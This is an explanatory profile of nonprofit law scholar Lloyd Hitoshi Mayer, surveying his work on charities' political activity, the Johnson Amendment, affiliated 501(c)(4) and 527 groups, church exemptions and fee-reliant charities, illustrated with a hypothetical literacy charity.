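# Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer: Nonprofit Law Scholar and Commentator on OpenAI

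## Who is Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer, and what law does he study?

Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer is an American legal scholar and professor at Notre Dame Law School in Indiana. He studies how American law governs charities, churches and other nonprofits, especially when they take part in politics. He previously spent almost ten years advising nonprofits at a Washington tax firm. He has also commented publicly on the structure of OpenAI, an AI developer in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company.

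### Training and career

Mayer earned an A.B. with distinction and honors from Stanford in 1989 and a law degree (J.D.) from Yale in 1994. According to his Notre Dame Law School faculty page, *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer*, at Yale he was a John M. Olin Fellow in Law and Economics, business editor of the *Yale Law and Policy Review* and an editor of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. His interest in regulation lasted, and the school lists among his fields "institutional choice theory", the study of which institution (a court, an agency, a legislature, the market) should handle a given problem.

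He then clerked for Judge Lowell A. Reed Jr. of the federal trial court for eastern Pennsylvania. *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer*, on the lawyers' directory Avvo, dates the clerkship to 1994–96 and his arrival at the law firm Caplin & Drysdale to 1996. Mortimer Caplin, a former commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), founded the firm, according to *Caplin & Drysdale, Chartered* in the legal guide Chambers. Mayer started as an associate and later became a member, roughly what other firms call a partner. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer* places him in the firm's Exempt Organizations Group. "Exempt organizations" is short for tax-exempt organizations, which federal law excuses from income tax because of their purpose.

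Much of an exempt-organizations lawyer's work is preventive. The lawyer sets up the new entity, applies to the IRS for exemption, and later advises on whether planned activities would put the exemption at risk. If one would, the client may be able to put it in a separate affiliate. If the IRS opens an audit, the lawyer defends the client. Caplin & Drysdale warns that, besides owing tax, an audited client may lose credibility with donors, tax-exempt financing, and possibly the exemption itself. The lawyer also deals with state attorneys general.

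These lawyers have had little official guidance on politics. Adler & Colvin's *Political Tax Law After Citizens United* (2018), by practitioners in the same field, describes Treasury regulations that barely elaborate on what counts as political intervention by a charity. Court cases are few and mostly involve blatant violations. The IRS stopped issuing revenue rulings on the question in the 1980s and resumed only in 2007, so advisers had to "read the tea leaves" in the meantime.

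The two earliest publications on Mayer's list come from this practice. They are a 2004 article in the *Journal of Taxation* on an IRS ruling about political advertising and a 2005 handbook chapter on the taxation of private foundations, which he wrote with Douglas N. Varley.

Mayer joined Notre Dame as an associate professor in 2005, became a full professor in 2011, and served as Associate Dean for Academic Affairs from 2011 to 2015. His author's note to a 2006 draft still lists him as "Of Counsel" at Caplin & Drysdale, a title for a lawyer with a continuing but looser connection to a firm, and Avvo lists him there until 2011. He now teaches not-for-profit organizations, election law, the taxation of business enterprises, and professional responsibility. He also lectures at Notre Dame's business school on legal issues facing nonprofits, according to the American Law Institute's *Lloyd H.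 Mayer*. He is an elected member of that institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars whose restatements of the law American courts often follow. Notre Dame also named him to its 2018 All-Faculty Team, an honor the provost presents on the field during a home football game (Caplin & Drysdale, 2018).

Students probably know Mayer best from *Nonprofit Organizations, Cases and Materials*, a casebook, or textbook of edited court decisions with notes and problems. He writes it with James J. Fishman of Pace University and Stephen Schwarz, an emeritus professor at the University of California's Hastings law school. The sixth edition, published in June 2021, is still the latest in the catalogue of its publisher, West Academic. The fifth edition examines the same organizations twice, first under state law, which covers how a nonprofit forms, governs itself and dissolves, and then under federal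 tax law. Nearly everything Mayer writes about concerns one of these two bodies of law or how they interact.

### Exemption, deduction and two kinds of charity

In a hypothetical example, three retired teachers in Indiana start Harlan Street Tutors, an organization to teach adults to read. They first form a nonprofit corporation under Indiana law. A nonprofit may take in more than it spends, but nobody owns the surplus, so the directors cannot pay it out as dividends. The teachers then apply to the IRS for recognition under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers organizations with charitable, religious, educational or similar purposes.

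If the IRS agrees, Harlan Street Tutors gets two separate benefits. The exemption means it pays no income tax on its ordinary revenue. The deduction means its donors can usually subtract their gifts from their taxable income. Mayer is careful to distinguish the two, which newspapers tend to conflate. In a 2022 interview with Michael E. Hartmann for the website Philanthropy Daily, he called the deduction "almost certainly a subsidy" but said the exemption was harder to classify, since most of what a charity takes in, such as gifts, would go untaxed anyway.

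A donor in the 24% tax bracket who deducts a $1,000 gift saves $240, so the Treasury has in effect paid about a quarter of it. The exemption adds nothing to that gift. But if Harlan Street Tutors had $2 million in the bank earning 5% a year, the exemption would save it the 21% tax that an ordinary corporation would owe on that $100,000, or $21,000 a year. This is why Mayer told Hartmann that the exemption matters most for organizations with large investments, such as the big universities and private foundations.

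The code further divides 501(c)(3) charities into public charities and private foundations. A public charity draws broad support from the public, while a private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company. Since 1969, private foundations have also faced stricter rules, including restrictions on dealings with their insiders ("self-dealing"), the share of a business they may hold, and investments that could jeopardize their mission. Thomas Troyer, a lawyer at Mayer's old firm, was a principal author of the Treasury study behind these rules. If one rich donor supplied all the money for Harlan Street Tutors, its lawyer would need to know early whether it was a public charity or a private foundation.

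Mayer and Varley's 106-page chapter on these rules appeared in Civic Research Institute's *Complete Guide to Nonprofit Organizations* (2005), a reference work for practitioners, advisers and board members. Varley had relevant experience from serving on the American Bar Association task force behind Gallagher and Ferguson's *Report of Task Force on Revision and Simplification of Rules*, which compares how tax law treats foundations and public charities.

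### Charities, social welfare groups and 527s

"Nonprofit" is a much broader term than "charity". The law firm Montgomery McCracken (2022) complained in a training text that press coverage of politically active "nonprofits" was accurate but misleading, because many readers take the word to mean charities, which are barred from taking part in election campaigns.

Say that a state senator has voted twice against money for adult literacy, and the teachers would like the senator to lose. Harlan Street Tutors cannot help. Since 1954 the campaign intervention ban, also known as the Johnson Amendment, has barred 501(c)(3) charities from supporting or opposing candidates. The charity may lobby for a literacy bill, within limits, but it may not work against the senator. (Churches are now a disputed case. In 2025 the IRS said that they may endorse candidates despite the statute, a change that Mayer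 wrote about in an article listed on Notre Dame News' *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer*.)

Mayer gave Hartmann two reasons for limiting charities' politics. The first is that donors can't deduct gifts to candidates, so if charities could spend deductible gifts on campaigns, donors would route their political money through charities. The second, which he thought subtler and perhaps more important, is that people expect charities to stand somewhat apart from government, and a subsidized charity that tries to steer the government strains that expectation.

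The teachers could also form a sister organization, Harlan Street Action, under section 501(c)(4), which covers "social welfare" groups such as the Sierra Club and the National Rifle Association. Its donors would get no charitable deduction, but it could openly oppose the senator as long as campaigning was not its primary activity. Mayer (2006) recounts in *The Much Maligned 527 and Institutional Choice* that the Treasury reached this rule only after "some flip-flopping", and notes that it was still unclear how to identify an organization's primary activity.

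A 501(c)(4) organization that pays for campaign work from its general funds also owes tax at the top corporate rate on its net investment income or its campaign spending, whichever is less. Harlan Street Action, with $10,000 of interest and $30,000 of advertisements against the senator, would owe 21% of $10,000, about $2,100. With no investment income, it would owe nothing. The rule is meant only to stop an organization from earning investment income tax-free and then spending it on elections.

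If the teachers care about little except the election, the right choice is a 527 organization, a tax-exempt group formed mainly to influence elections and named after another section of the tax code. Before Congress added that section in 1975, it was unclear how such groups should be taxed. The IRS held that they were taxable but that contributions to them were gifts and so not income, then made its position less clear by trying to tax the Communist Party. Section 527 resolved this by exempting contributions set aside for political work and taxing investment income.

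Secrecy made 527s notorious. Congress had apparently assumed that election law would force them to report their donors, but election law covered a narrower range of activity than the tax definition of politics. Some groups arranged their activities to meet the tax definition while staying outside election law, and reported to nobody. Congress closed the gap in 2000. A new 527 must generally notify the IRS within 24 hours of its creation and then disclose every donor who gives $200 or more in a year, unless it already makes similar disclosures under election law. A 501(c)(4) organization that spends its own general funds on the same advertisements does not have to file these reports with the IRS. So the teachers' choice of legal form would also determine how much voters could learn about who paid for the advertisements.

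All of this depends on telling campaign advertisements from issue advertisements, which was the subject of Mayer's 2004 article. The IRS had issued *Revenue Ruling 2004-6* just before an election year, for social welfare groups, unions and trade associations. The ruling analyzes six hypothetical advertisements. All six identify a candidate, appear shortly before the election and target its voters, so those facts alone don't determine whether an advertisement is a campaign advertisement.

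In one example, a union asks readers to call both of their senators about police funding. Only one senator is up for re-election, the advertisement doesn't mention either senator's position, and the union has run similar ones all year. The IRS did not count this as campaign spending. In another, a trade association criticizes a senator's record on trade just before the Senate votes on a bill that the advertisement names. The IRS did not count that one either. But it did count an advertisement that praises a senator's votes for hospital funding and asks readers to tell the senator they agree, because the Senate had no vote scheduled and the sponsor had no history of such advertisements. If Harlan Street Action wants to attack the senator's literacy votes without paying the tax, its lawyer should check the legislative calendar before considering the advertisement's tone.

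Lawyers disagreed about whether this helped. The ACLU (2004) wrote to the IRS that a test based on all the "facts and circumstances" was inherently vague, and asked for a bright line. Colvin and Fei (2004), in *Attorneys Raise Concerns About Revenue Ruling on Advocacy Ads*, also had criticisms, but began by telling the IRS that any guidance in this area was "welcome and useful". Mayer expressed a similar view in his title, "Useful Guidance in Revenue Ruling 2004-6". Two years later, writing as an academic, he acknowledged that the facts-and-circumstances approach makes it hard to find any general principle. These positions are compatible, because a lawyer who has to approve an advertisement quickly can use a close example even if no principle stands behind it. The IRS still lists the ruling among its guidance on political activity.

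### Charitable purpose, private benefit and the two regulators

The teachers wrote in their founding documents that Harlan Street Tutors exists to teach adults to read, and the law binds the charity's assets to that charitable purpose. If the teachers lose interest after twenty years, they cannot sell the building and split the proceeds. The money must still serve charity, normally through another organization with a similar aim. They also cannot turn the charity into a tutoring company and keep the value that donors built up. The state-law part of the casebook has separate sections on dissolution and conversion to for-profit form.

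Private benefit is gain to private persons from a charity's work or assets. Tax law limits it but doesn't forbid all of it. A landlord who rents rooms to Harlan Street Tutors at the market rate gains something, and this is allowed. If the landlord is a founder's son and charges double, the charity is serving the founder's family. In *Determination Letter 1250027* (2012), the IRS refused 501(c)(3) status to an organization after finding that it was run to a large extent as a business and that the founder and his wife stood to gain from it personally.

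The IRS and the state attorney general could both take up the case of the overpriced lease. The IRS can audit the charity, tax insiders who take too much, and in a bad enough case revoke the exemption, but it cannot appoint a new board. The attorney general enforces the directors' duties on behalf of the public. This matters because a charity has no shareholders to sue when directors misbehave, and donors and pupils usually lack standing. The attorney general can ask a court to make the directors repay the money or to remove them. An advertisement against the senator is mainly a matter for the IRS, because the ban on campaign intervention is a condition of federal tax status.

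When the IRS proposed rules that would revoke the tax exemptions of colleges that use race in their policies, Mayer expected schools to change those policies before the rules took effect. "The chilling effect is very real," he said in a press report quoted by Notre Dame News.

Information does not pass easily between the two levels of government either. In a Notre Dame news item preserved by Distant Reader, Mayer pointed out that charities had to give the IRS the names of their major donors, but only a few states asked for the same list. California did, and two nonprofits sued, arguing that the demand would scare donors away. The Supreme Court ruled for them on First Amendment grounds in July 2021. California can no longer require every charity to hand over its donor list in advance, but an attorney general who suspects that a donor is behind the lease at Harlan Street Tutors can still demand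 records in an investigation.

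## What has he argued about charities and churches in politics?

Mayer has mostly favored reforming the campaign intervention ban over abolishing it. He wants clearer boundaries and more reliance on election law. Sermons are the hard case, and his view of them has changed since 2009.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what the ban is for. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added it to a tax bill on the Senate floor in 1954 without explaining it. In *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics*, Mayer (2024) quotes the IRS's conclusion after it compared four theories: "Perhaps all four are true; nothing is certain." There is no evidence that Johnson or anyone else in Congress was thinking about churches.

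### Enforcing a vague rule

In *Grasping Smoke* (2007), Mayer asked how often charities break the ban and what the IRS could do about it. The agency had started a dedicated enforcement program in 2004. *Politics at the Pulpit* (Mayer, 2009) reports that for that election year the IRS found violations by 42 houses of worship, and 12 instances of an official endorsing or opposing a candidate during a normal service. The true numbers were probably much higher. In a 2001 survey, 6% of evangelical Protestant, 2% of mainline Protestant and 1% of Catholic clergy said they had endorsed a candidate from the pulpit during the 2000 election year. The country had more than 340,000 houses of worship, so even 2% would be more than 6,800.

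Mayer concluded in 2007 that expensive or high-profile violations were fairly rare, but that small and mostly inadvertent ones might be much more common than the IRS's figures indicated. He thought the small ones still mattered because they could get charities used to ignoring the law, and because the public thinks well of charities, so an endorsement from one may sway an election.

He proposed that the IRS rely less on complaints and look for violations itself in websites, press reports and state campaign finance filings. He also wanted the Treasury to write safe harbors, which are specific descriptions of common activities that are always allowed. With a safe harbor for candidate forums, Harlan Street Tutors might know that it could host a debate if it invited every candidate and gave them equal time. The IRS would keep its facts-and-circumstances test as a backstop against abuse. Organizations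 that broke the rules for the first time, apparently by accident, would get a warning, while repeat and deliberate violators would face fines or lose their exemption.

Critics see the vagueness as a reason to doubt the ban itself. The Institute for Free Speech, in *Understanding the History and Impact of the Johnson Amendment*, asks how a Catholic leader could preach against abortion without indirectly approving of some candidates' views. Brunson, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues in *A New Johnson Amendment* that the ban is overly broad and probably unconstitutional. He says it silences cautious charities while doing nothing to stop bad actors. This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the ban in practice, and Mayer accepts much of it. But vagueness is an argument for clearer rules, and safe harbors would reassure cautious charities without letting anyone spend deductible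 gifts on elections. Brunson himself wants to replace the ban, not just repeal it.

Mayer (2018), in *When Soft Law Meets Hard Politics*, expected less of the IRS. Elections move too fast for it, since an audit of an October mailing won't finish before the November vote. Mayer tried to combine other scholars' piecemeal fixes into one scheme that relied more on federal and state election laws and the agencies that enforce them, to channel nonprofits' political activity rather than prohibit it. The scheme applies institutional choice theory, and it only works if the election agencies do better than the IRS, which isn't obvious given how often the Federal Election Commission has deadlocked.

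### One message from three senders

Suppose the Harlan Street teachers want to spend $10,000 on a mailing that reads "Vote against the senator who cut adult literacy."

If Harlan Street Tutors, the 501(c)(3) charity, pays for the mailing attacking a senator, it breaks the ban. In theory, even a slight violation means a charity loses its tax exemption and its eligibility for deductible gifts, but in practice the IRS has usually sent a warning letter and required new policies. If donors in the 24% bracket had deducted the gifts that funded the mailing, the Treasury would have paid $2,400 of its cost.

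Harlan Street Action, the 501(c)(4) organization, can legally pay for the mailing if it stays within the primary-activity limit, but its donors would bear the full $10,000. Donors to a 527 organization would also bear the full amount. That organization could campaign all year but would have to disclose its donors' names.

The three senders can be largely the same people. The IRS has long allowed a charity to have a 501(c)(4) affiliate with the same directors, office and staff, and a similar name. The two must divide shared costs reasonably, and the charity's money can't pay for anything the charity could not do itself. If a shared employee earning $60,000 spends a tenth of the year on the mailing, Harlan Street Action has to cover $6,000 of that salary. The charity may not be directly affiliated with a 527 organization, but the 501(c)(4) may, so the teachers can link the charity to a 527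 organization through the 501(c)(4).

Real groups do this on a large scale. Americans for Prosperity has a 501(c)(3) foundation, a 501(c)(4) organization and a Super PAC, which spent $69 million in the 2022 election cycle. A Super PAC is a 527 organization that can take unlimited contributions because it operates independently of candidates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its charitable foundation have the same chief executive. In August 2023 a House committee asked for information about such relationships, and Mayer and four other scholars sent a joint response.

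His 2024 essay compares this with election law, which takes nearly the opposite approach. If the senator's opponent requested the mailing, federal law and many state laws would count the $10,000 as a contribution to the opponent's campaign, subject to contribution limits, even though the opponent has no legal control over the group. Without that rule, a donor who had reached the limit could pay the candidate's printer. Tax law, however, does not attribute the mailing to the charity even if the same five people run both organizations.

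Whether tax law should do so depends on why the ban exists. If its only purpose is to keep deductible money out of politics, separate bank accounts are enough. But some scholars think politics damages charities more directly, by distracting managers or reducing the satisfaction donors get from giving. On that view, the affiliate is a loophole. For example, Harlan Street Tutors could run a public campaign about illiteracy in September, and Harlan Street Action's October mailing would then reach readers who already cared about the issue.

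Mayer does not choose between these two views in the essay, but in a footnote he lists his own 2023 article, *Nonprofits, Taxes, and Speech*, among the works that rely mainly or entirely on the deduction. The year before that article, however, he had told Hartmann that charities' separateness from government was perhaps the more important reason. He says that for a stricter rule, Congress or scholars would first have to establish that politics is inconsistent with charity, and the Supreme Court would then have to abandon its view that the affiliate option makes the limits on charities constitutional.

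Notre Dame Law School also lists *A (Partial) Defense of Section 501(c)(4)'s "Catchall" Nature* (2018) among Mayer's publications. Section 501(c)(4) is a catchall because "social welfare" can describe groups with almost nothing in common. That breadth is easier to defend if the groups gain little from their tax exemption, and how much they gain depends on when an exemption is a subsidy.

### When is an exemption a subsidy?

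Mayer and the tax scholar Ellen P. Aprill stated their position in the title of a 2021 article, *Tax Exemption Is Not a Subsidy – Except for When It Is*. The exception is probably investment earnings, which Mayer singled out when he spoke to Hartmann.

The label matters because of a constitutional doctrine called unconstitutional conditions. The government may not offer a benefit on condition that the recipient give up a constitutional right, but it may decline to pay for someone's speech. In *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a charity's challenge to the limit on lobbying, ruling that Congress had chosen not to subsidize lobbying. The Court counted both the exemption and the deduction as subsidies. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result only because the charity could still lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate, and later decisions adopted his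 reasoning.

If Congress threatened to revoke Harlan Street Action's tax exemption for criticizing a candidate, the threat would look like a penalty on speech. Most of the group's money comes from gifts that would not be taxable income anyway, so there would be no subsidy to withdraw. The group does earn interest tax-free, but the tax it owes when it campaigns already cancels that benefit. The ban on campaigning by Harlan Street Tutors has a firmer basis because its donors can deduct their gifts.

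The strongest constitutional objection to the ban is that it makes charities choose between their tax status and their political speech. Mayer answers that a charity's leaders can keep both by speaking through an affiliate that uses non-deductible money. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* that the Supreme Court has not yet heard a First Amendment challenge to the ban, so Mayer's answer rests on lobbying cases and lower-court decisions.

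In 2025, Mayer took up a related question in *Are Nonprofit Tax Exemptions and Deductions "Federal Financial Assistance"? Should They Be?* Several civil rights laws apply to institutions that receive "federal financial assistance". If a tax benefit counts, a private school that accepts no federal grants would still have to obey those laws because it is a charity. A broad definition of subsidy therefore gives the government more room to attach conditions of every kind, not only limits on political activity.

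### Sermons

The affiliate solution works badly for a sermon. *Politics at the Pulpit* is about this problem. In it, Mayer disclosed that he had helped represent houses of worship or other charities under IRS investigation for campaign intervention.

He thought a challenge under the First Amendment's Free Exercise Clause would probably fail under existing case law, but that one under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 (RFRA) was more promising. Under RFRA, if a federal law substantially burdens someone's religious exercise, the government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to further a compelling interest.

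The main obstacle was *Branch Ministries v. Rossotti* (2000). A church had bought full-page newspaper advertisements urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton in 1992, and the IRS revoked its tax exemption. The federal appeals court in Washington found no substantial burden because the church would lose only money, could regain its status by staying out of future campaigns, and could campaign through a 501(c)(4) affiliate.

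Mayer replied with a hypothetical pastor who believes that congregants risk damnation if they vote for certain candidates. If the pastor wants to warn them by letter, an affiliate can pay for the time and postage, plus a fair price for the mailing list. But the pastor's faith might require the warning to be a sermon to the gathered congregation. The IRS treats anything said through a charity's official channels as the charity's own speech, whoever pays. Even if it didn't, nobody could say what the sermon cost. The cost might include only a few hours of the pastor's time, or the whole service, since the congregation would not otherwise be there to listen. The IRS had also indicated that a charity can't give an affiliate preferential access, so the church might have to offer its pulpit to the public on the same terms.

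Mayer argued that the burden on such a church was substantial and that the government would probably fail the rest of the test. The resulting narrow exception covered in-person sermons at regular services, but not television broadcasts, and applied only where religious belief motivated both the message and the choice to preach it.

He also made a more ambitious argument based on the "church autonomy" doctrine, which keeps courts out of matters such as disputes within a church and the hiring of ministers. If courts extended the doctrine to teaching within a congregation, he argued, it would protect all internal religious communications, including newsletters.

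Tobin (2007) had defended the ban as constitutional and worthwhile. A church can escape the ban by giving up deductible gifts, but Mayer argued that losing the deduction works like a fine on churches whose beliefs require political preaching, because churches never apply for the deduction. They have received it automatically since 1917, and Congress added the ban only in 1954. Mayer admitted that his argument might be too broad, because it could also excuse a church that overpaid its pastor. He therefore limited it to religious teaching, without which a faith can't pass on its beliefs.

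I find this the weakest part of the article. An automatic benefit still costs the Treasury money, and the ban is supposed to prevent political sermons paid for with deductible gifts. Still, a reviewer who had publicly argued that the ban was constitutional chose the article for Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend recent work they like.

Mayer later moved toward the other side. In *Is Tax Law Different?*, Mayer (2023) concluded that neither the Constitution nor RFRA requires exempting religious organizations from existing tax-law limits on their activities, even when belief motivates the activity. He now thought these limits were the least restrictive means available. If these limits include the campaign intervention ban, this is the test he had expected the government to fail in 2009.

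### Who counts as a church?

A special rule for sermons would make church status more valuable, and churches already have advantages over other charities. Mayer's *Is Tax Law Different?* explains that churches need not apply to the IRS for exemption or file annual returns, and that special procedures limit IRS inquiries into them. An advocacy group that the IRS recognized as a church could therefore stop disclosing its finances to the public.

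Mayer and Aprill discussed the problem in *21st Century Churches and Federal Tax Law* (2024). Mayer favors narrowing which groups count as churches or associations of churches. In 2025, he observed that some organizations that stretch the usual meaning of "church" had won IRS recognition.

### The IRS changes its position

In 2024 the National Religious Broadcasters, another religious nonprofit and two churches sued the IRS over the ban. At first the agency relied on the subsidy argument. In December it wrote that the plaintiffs "remain free to intervene in political campaigns" without the tax benefits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Court Strikes Down Proposed Settlement in Johnson Amendment Case*.

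On July 7, 2025, the IRS, under the Trump administration, and the plaintiffs asked a federal court in Texas to approve a settlement. In their filing, they said that a house of worship does not "participate" or "intervene" in a campaign when it speaks to its congregation about elections through its customary channels, in connection with religious services. They compared such speech to a family discussion about candidates (quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell, *The IRS Revisits the Johnson Amendment*, 2025).

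This was broader than the narrow exception Mayer had proposed in 2009. In The Conversation's *IRS says churches may endorse political candidates despite a decades-old federal statute*, he said that it almost certainly covered church bulletins, but it was unclear whether it covered people watching a service online or a candidate invited to address the congregation. He added that the order would bind the IRS only for the two churches in the case. Other churches would have only a signal that the administration did not plan to enforce the ban against them.

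"I like the idea of such an exception," Mayer said in The College Fix's *Allowing churches to endorse candidates could have unintended consequences*, adding that he would support it as a matter of religious freedom. But he said that only Congress could create it, and that Congress had repeatedly refused. In 2002, for example, the House rejected such a bill 239 to 178. These views are consistent with his 2023 article, since an exception can be good policy without being a legal right. He also worried that an exception could hurt churches, because he took history to suggest that "the church tends to lose" when it gets too close to government. He said campaigns and politically active members would press reluctant pastors for endorsements, and a pastor who knowingly broke election law could face criminal penalties.

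Judge J. Campbell Barker dismissed the case on March 31, 2026, without deciding whether the ban is constitutional. As Bloomberg Government reported in *IRS Loses Bid to Approve Deal Allowing Church Political Speech* (2026), he found that two federal statutes restricting tax lawsuits left him no authority to approve the deal. The IRS had not revoked or denied anyone's exemption, so the plaintiffs had nothing to challenge.

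Mayer expected the ruling to preserve the ban's "chilling effect" on pastors, even though the IRS rarely enforces it. In Bloomberg Government's *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling* (2026), he said that most pastors know about the ban and avoid outright endorsements while making their preferences clear, but that they could be "much more blatant" with legal protection. Brian Galle, a law professor at Berkeley, said in the same report that the IRS generally has three years to act, so an administration that takes office in January 2029 could still pursue violations from 2026.

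Days after the ruling, Treasury and IRS (2026) announced that they would write guidance for houses of worship, which would seem to raise Mayer's separation-of-powers objection again. The plaintiffs appealed, and in September the Justice Department asked the appeals court to reverse Barker. According to The Christian Century's *DOJ asks appeals court to allow churches to endorse political candidates*, the department's lawyers argued that the church autonomy doctrine would bar the IRS from enforcing the ban against such speech. Seventeen years earlier, Mayer had proposed extending that doctrine to sermons.

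## What has he argued about charities that do business, and who should police them?

Mayer thinks paying customers can pull a charity away from its purpose, much as politics can, and that the law does little about it. He would counter customers' influence without banning fees. He would leave state attorneys general in charge of enforcement and give courts, board members and large donors a little more power.

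### Charities that live on fees

American charities get most of their money from customers, not donors. Mayer (2012), in *The “Independent” Sector*, reports that fees for services made up almost 70% of their revenue in 2005, while private donations and government grants made up a little over 20%. Charity hospitals got about 85% of their revenue from fees.

Tax law treats some fees more generously than others. Harlan Street Tutors can charge the full market price for reading lessons, because the law regards education as charitable in itself. Suppose it also keeps the books for other charities, which costs it $100 an hour. The IRS would generally count that as charitable work only if it charged $15 an hour or less, at least 85% below cost. At the market price, the bookkeeping would be an unrelated business, and it would owe corporate income tax on the profit. If the bookkeeping grew too large,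 Harlan Street Tutors could lose its exemption.

Most charities stay away from business unrelated to their charitable purposes. For 2006, charities filed about 14,000 returns reporting $6.5 billion in gross income from such business. A year later, some 313,000 charities reported total revenue of $1.4 trillion. Even if many charities underreport their unrelated income, nearly all the fees they collect must come from services like schooling and hospital care, where the law sets few conditions on price.

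Most theories of why charities exist assume that they benefit the public by doing something government, business and families would do less well. Mayer searched charity law for groups that might undermine this and found that the law restrains nearly all of them. For example, investors can't own a share of a charity's profits, and insiders can't take more than fair pay. But Mayer sees a gap, because nothing generally limits the influence of customers, who may care more about what they get for their money than about the public.

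His example is a college whose students and parents want restaurant-quality food, hotel-quality dormitories and a championship football team. The college can satisfy them only by spending money that could have gone to education. He explains hospitals' aggressive bill collection in the same way, since patients who pay in full presumably don't want to cover those who don't. The managers need not be greedy or dishonest to act this way, because they are responding to the people who pay the bills.

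However, customers don't always get what they want. Parents are poor judges of the quality of child care, so a center can ignore some of their wishes. A hospital with no competitor nearby can also ignore some of what its patients want. Accreditation agencies, churches and staff may also push back. When the leaders of Baptist Health System in Alabama tried to sell it to a for-profit company, its doctors forced the leaders out and stopped the sale.

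For this reason Mayer rejects a general ban on market-rate fees. He imagines the only hospital in a moderately well-off rural area. It has few poor patients to treat for free, keeps its prices low and breaks even only because of its tax benefits. A ban might close it, and no business would take its place. He would have regulators act industry by industry, and only where customers' private wishes have a strong potential to change what a charity does. They could then require a minimum level of donations (an idea he adapts from the scholars John Colombo and Mark Hall), give professional staff more say, or demand more disclosure. He also suggests that large endowments, which critics often attack, may help a university say no to its customers.

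He is wary of rules that directly dictate a charity's activities. The IRS requires charitable retirement communities to keep residents who run out of money. That rule may have led these communities to set stricter financial requirements for new residents than for-profit communities do. If the law required hospitals to provide a minimum amount of free care, some might treat it as a maximum.

The evidence for the theory is thin, as Mayer largely concedes. He wrote that someone would first have to review the research on fee-reliant charities to find out whether customers' influence needs countering. The hospital studies he cites are mixed on whether charity hospitals provide better care, but they indicate that charity hospitals are more likely than for-profit ones to offer services that lose money. So heavy reliance on fees has not made the two kinds of hospital identical. The theory also includes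 so many possible counterweights that it can fit almost any result, so it is more useful as a checklist for regulators than as a prediction.

### Can the board hold the line?

Brakman Reiser (2011) argues in *Charity Law's Essentials* that charities must ultimately police their own missions, because public enforcement undermines the autonomy that lets them innovate and take unpopular positions. She wants each board to have enough independent directors to keep the charity faithful to its mission.

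Mayer shares her dislike of government micromanagement but doubts that independent directors are enough. He argues that directors must also keep the charity solvent, so unless they control an independent source of money, such as an endowment, they may be unable to resist the people who provide the charity's money. He does cite evidence that boards with more independence produce more accurate financial reports.

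Mayer covered the legal duties of charity directors in a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Fiduciary Law* (2019). A fiduciary is someone who must act for another's benefit. American law generally requires directors to inform themselves and use reasonable judgment (the duty of care) and to put the charity's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). Some lawyers add a duty of obedience to the charity's stated purpose.

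Suppose a charity called Harlan Street Tutors wholly owns a company that sells scheduling software to private schools. The company earns $500,000, pays 21% of it ($105,000) in federal tax and can send the remaining $395,000 to the charity as a dividend. If it does, and gifts bring in another $50,000, the company supplies almost nine-tenths of the charity's income.

The company's manager now proposes to keep all the profit for three years and expand. The charity's directors should ask for forecasts and compare what its pupils would lose now with what they might gain later. A director who owns part of a firm that would get work from the expansion should disclose that and stay out of the vote. The board can approve the plan if it reasonably expects more money for literacy in the end, but not just because the directors would enjoy running a bigger company, since the charity holds those shares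 to teach adults to read.

The board has formal control because it can replace the company's directors, but it may hesitate to oppose a manager who brings in nine-tenths of the charity's money. Mayer's 2012 article was about customers, not subsidiaries, but his doubt about boards readily applies here too. If Harlan Street Tutors also had an $8 million endowment earning 5%, or $400,000 a year, its board would find it much easier to say no to the manager.

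### Companies with a social aim

The teachers could instead have started a social enterprise, a business that pursues a social aim as well as profit. One form is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. It could sell shares, which a charity cannot do, to raise $1 million for new classrooms. But it would owe income tax on its profits, and donors could not deduct their gifts to it.

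Some scholars think the tax code should treat such companies more favorably. Anup Malani and Eric Posner proposed in 2007 giving for-profit corporations tax-exempt treatment for their mission-driven activities. Tahk (2014), in *Crossing the Tax Code's For-Profit/Nonprofit Border*, wanted to loosen the boundary between for-profit and nonprofit organizations so that they would collaborate more, and thought Congress and the IRS could do this with several basic measures.

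Mayer and Joseph R. Ganahl contributed to this debate with *Taxing Social Enterprise* (2014), which other scholars have cited alongside replies to Malani and Posner such as Benjamin Leff's "The Case Against For-Profit Charity". The legal news site JD Supra describes Mayer's follow-up chapter, published in 2018, as being about whether changing tax law to accommodate social enterprise is necessary or even desirable. Notre Dame Law School lists a 2022 handbook chapter by Mayer, *Searching for the Optimal Legal Limits on Charity Entrepreneurship*.

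His 2012 article gives a reason to be cautious about tax breaks. Charity law excludes investors completely because they would want a return, but a social enterprise admits them. If a company earned $100,000 and Congress waived the 21% tax, the company would keep another $21,000. Unless the statute also required the company to spend that money on its mission, shareholders could take it as a dividend. This objection applies less to Malani and Posner's proposal than to a blanket exemption, because their proposal covers only mission-driven activities, but the IRS would have to decide which activities qualified.

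State law has also been slow to deal with such companies. Mayer said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Watchdogs Seek to Modernize Nonprofit Oversight* that many legal questions about crowdfunding, viral campaigns and businesses that attract customers with a social mission were unresolved. Only about half the states had laws on hybrid entities at the time.

### Who should do the policing?

Garment and Lenkowsky, writing on an Indiana University philanthropy blog, contrast Britain's unified system of charity regulation with the American one, which they call "a multivalent mess". They describe an underfunded IRS that shares the work with 50 attorneys general, who each have their own doctrines and politics.

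Mayer published two law review articles on these problems in 2016. In one he considers whether the IRS should change or surrender its oversight of tax-exempt organizations, and in the other whether fragmented oversight works. In a magazine piece, *The Rising of the States in Nonprofit Oversight*, Mayer (2016) wrote that the states were organizing among themselves, and he thought they were likely to make real advances in regulation and enforcement.

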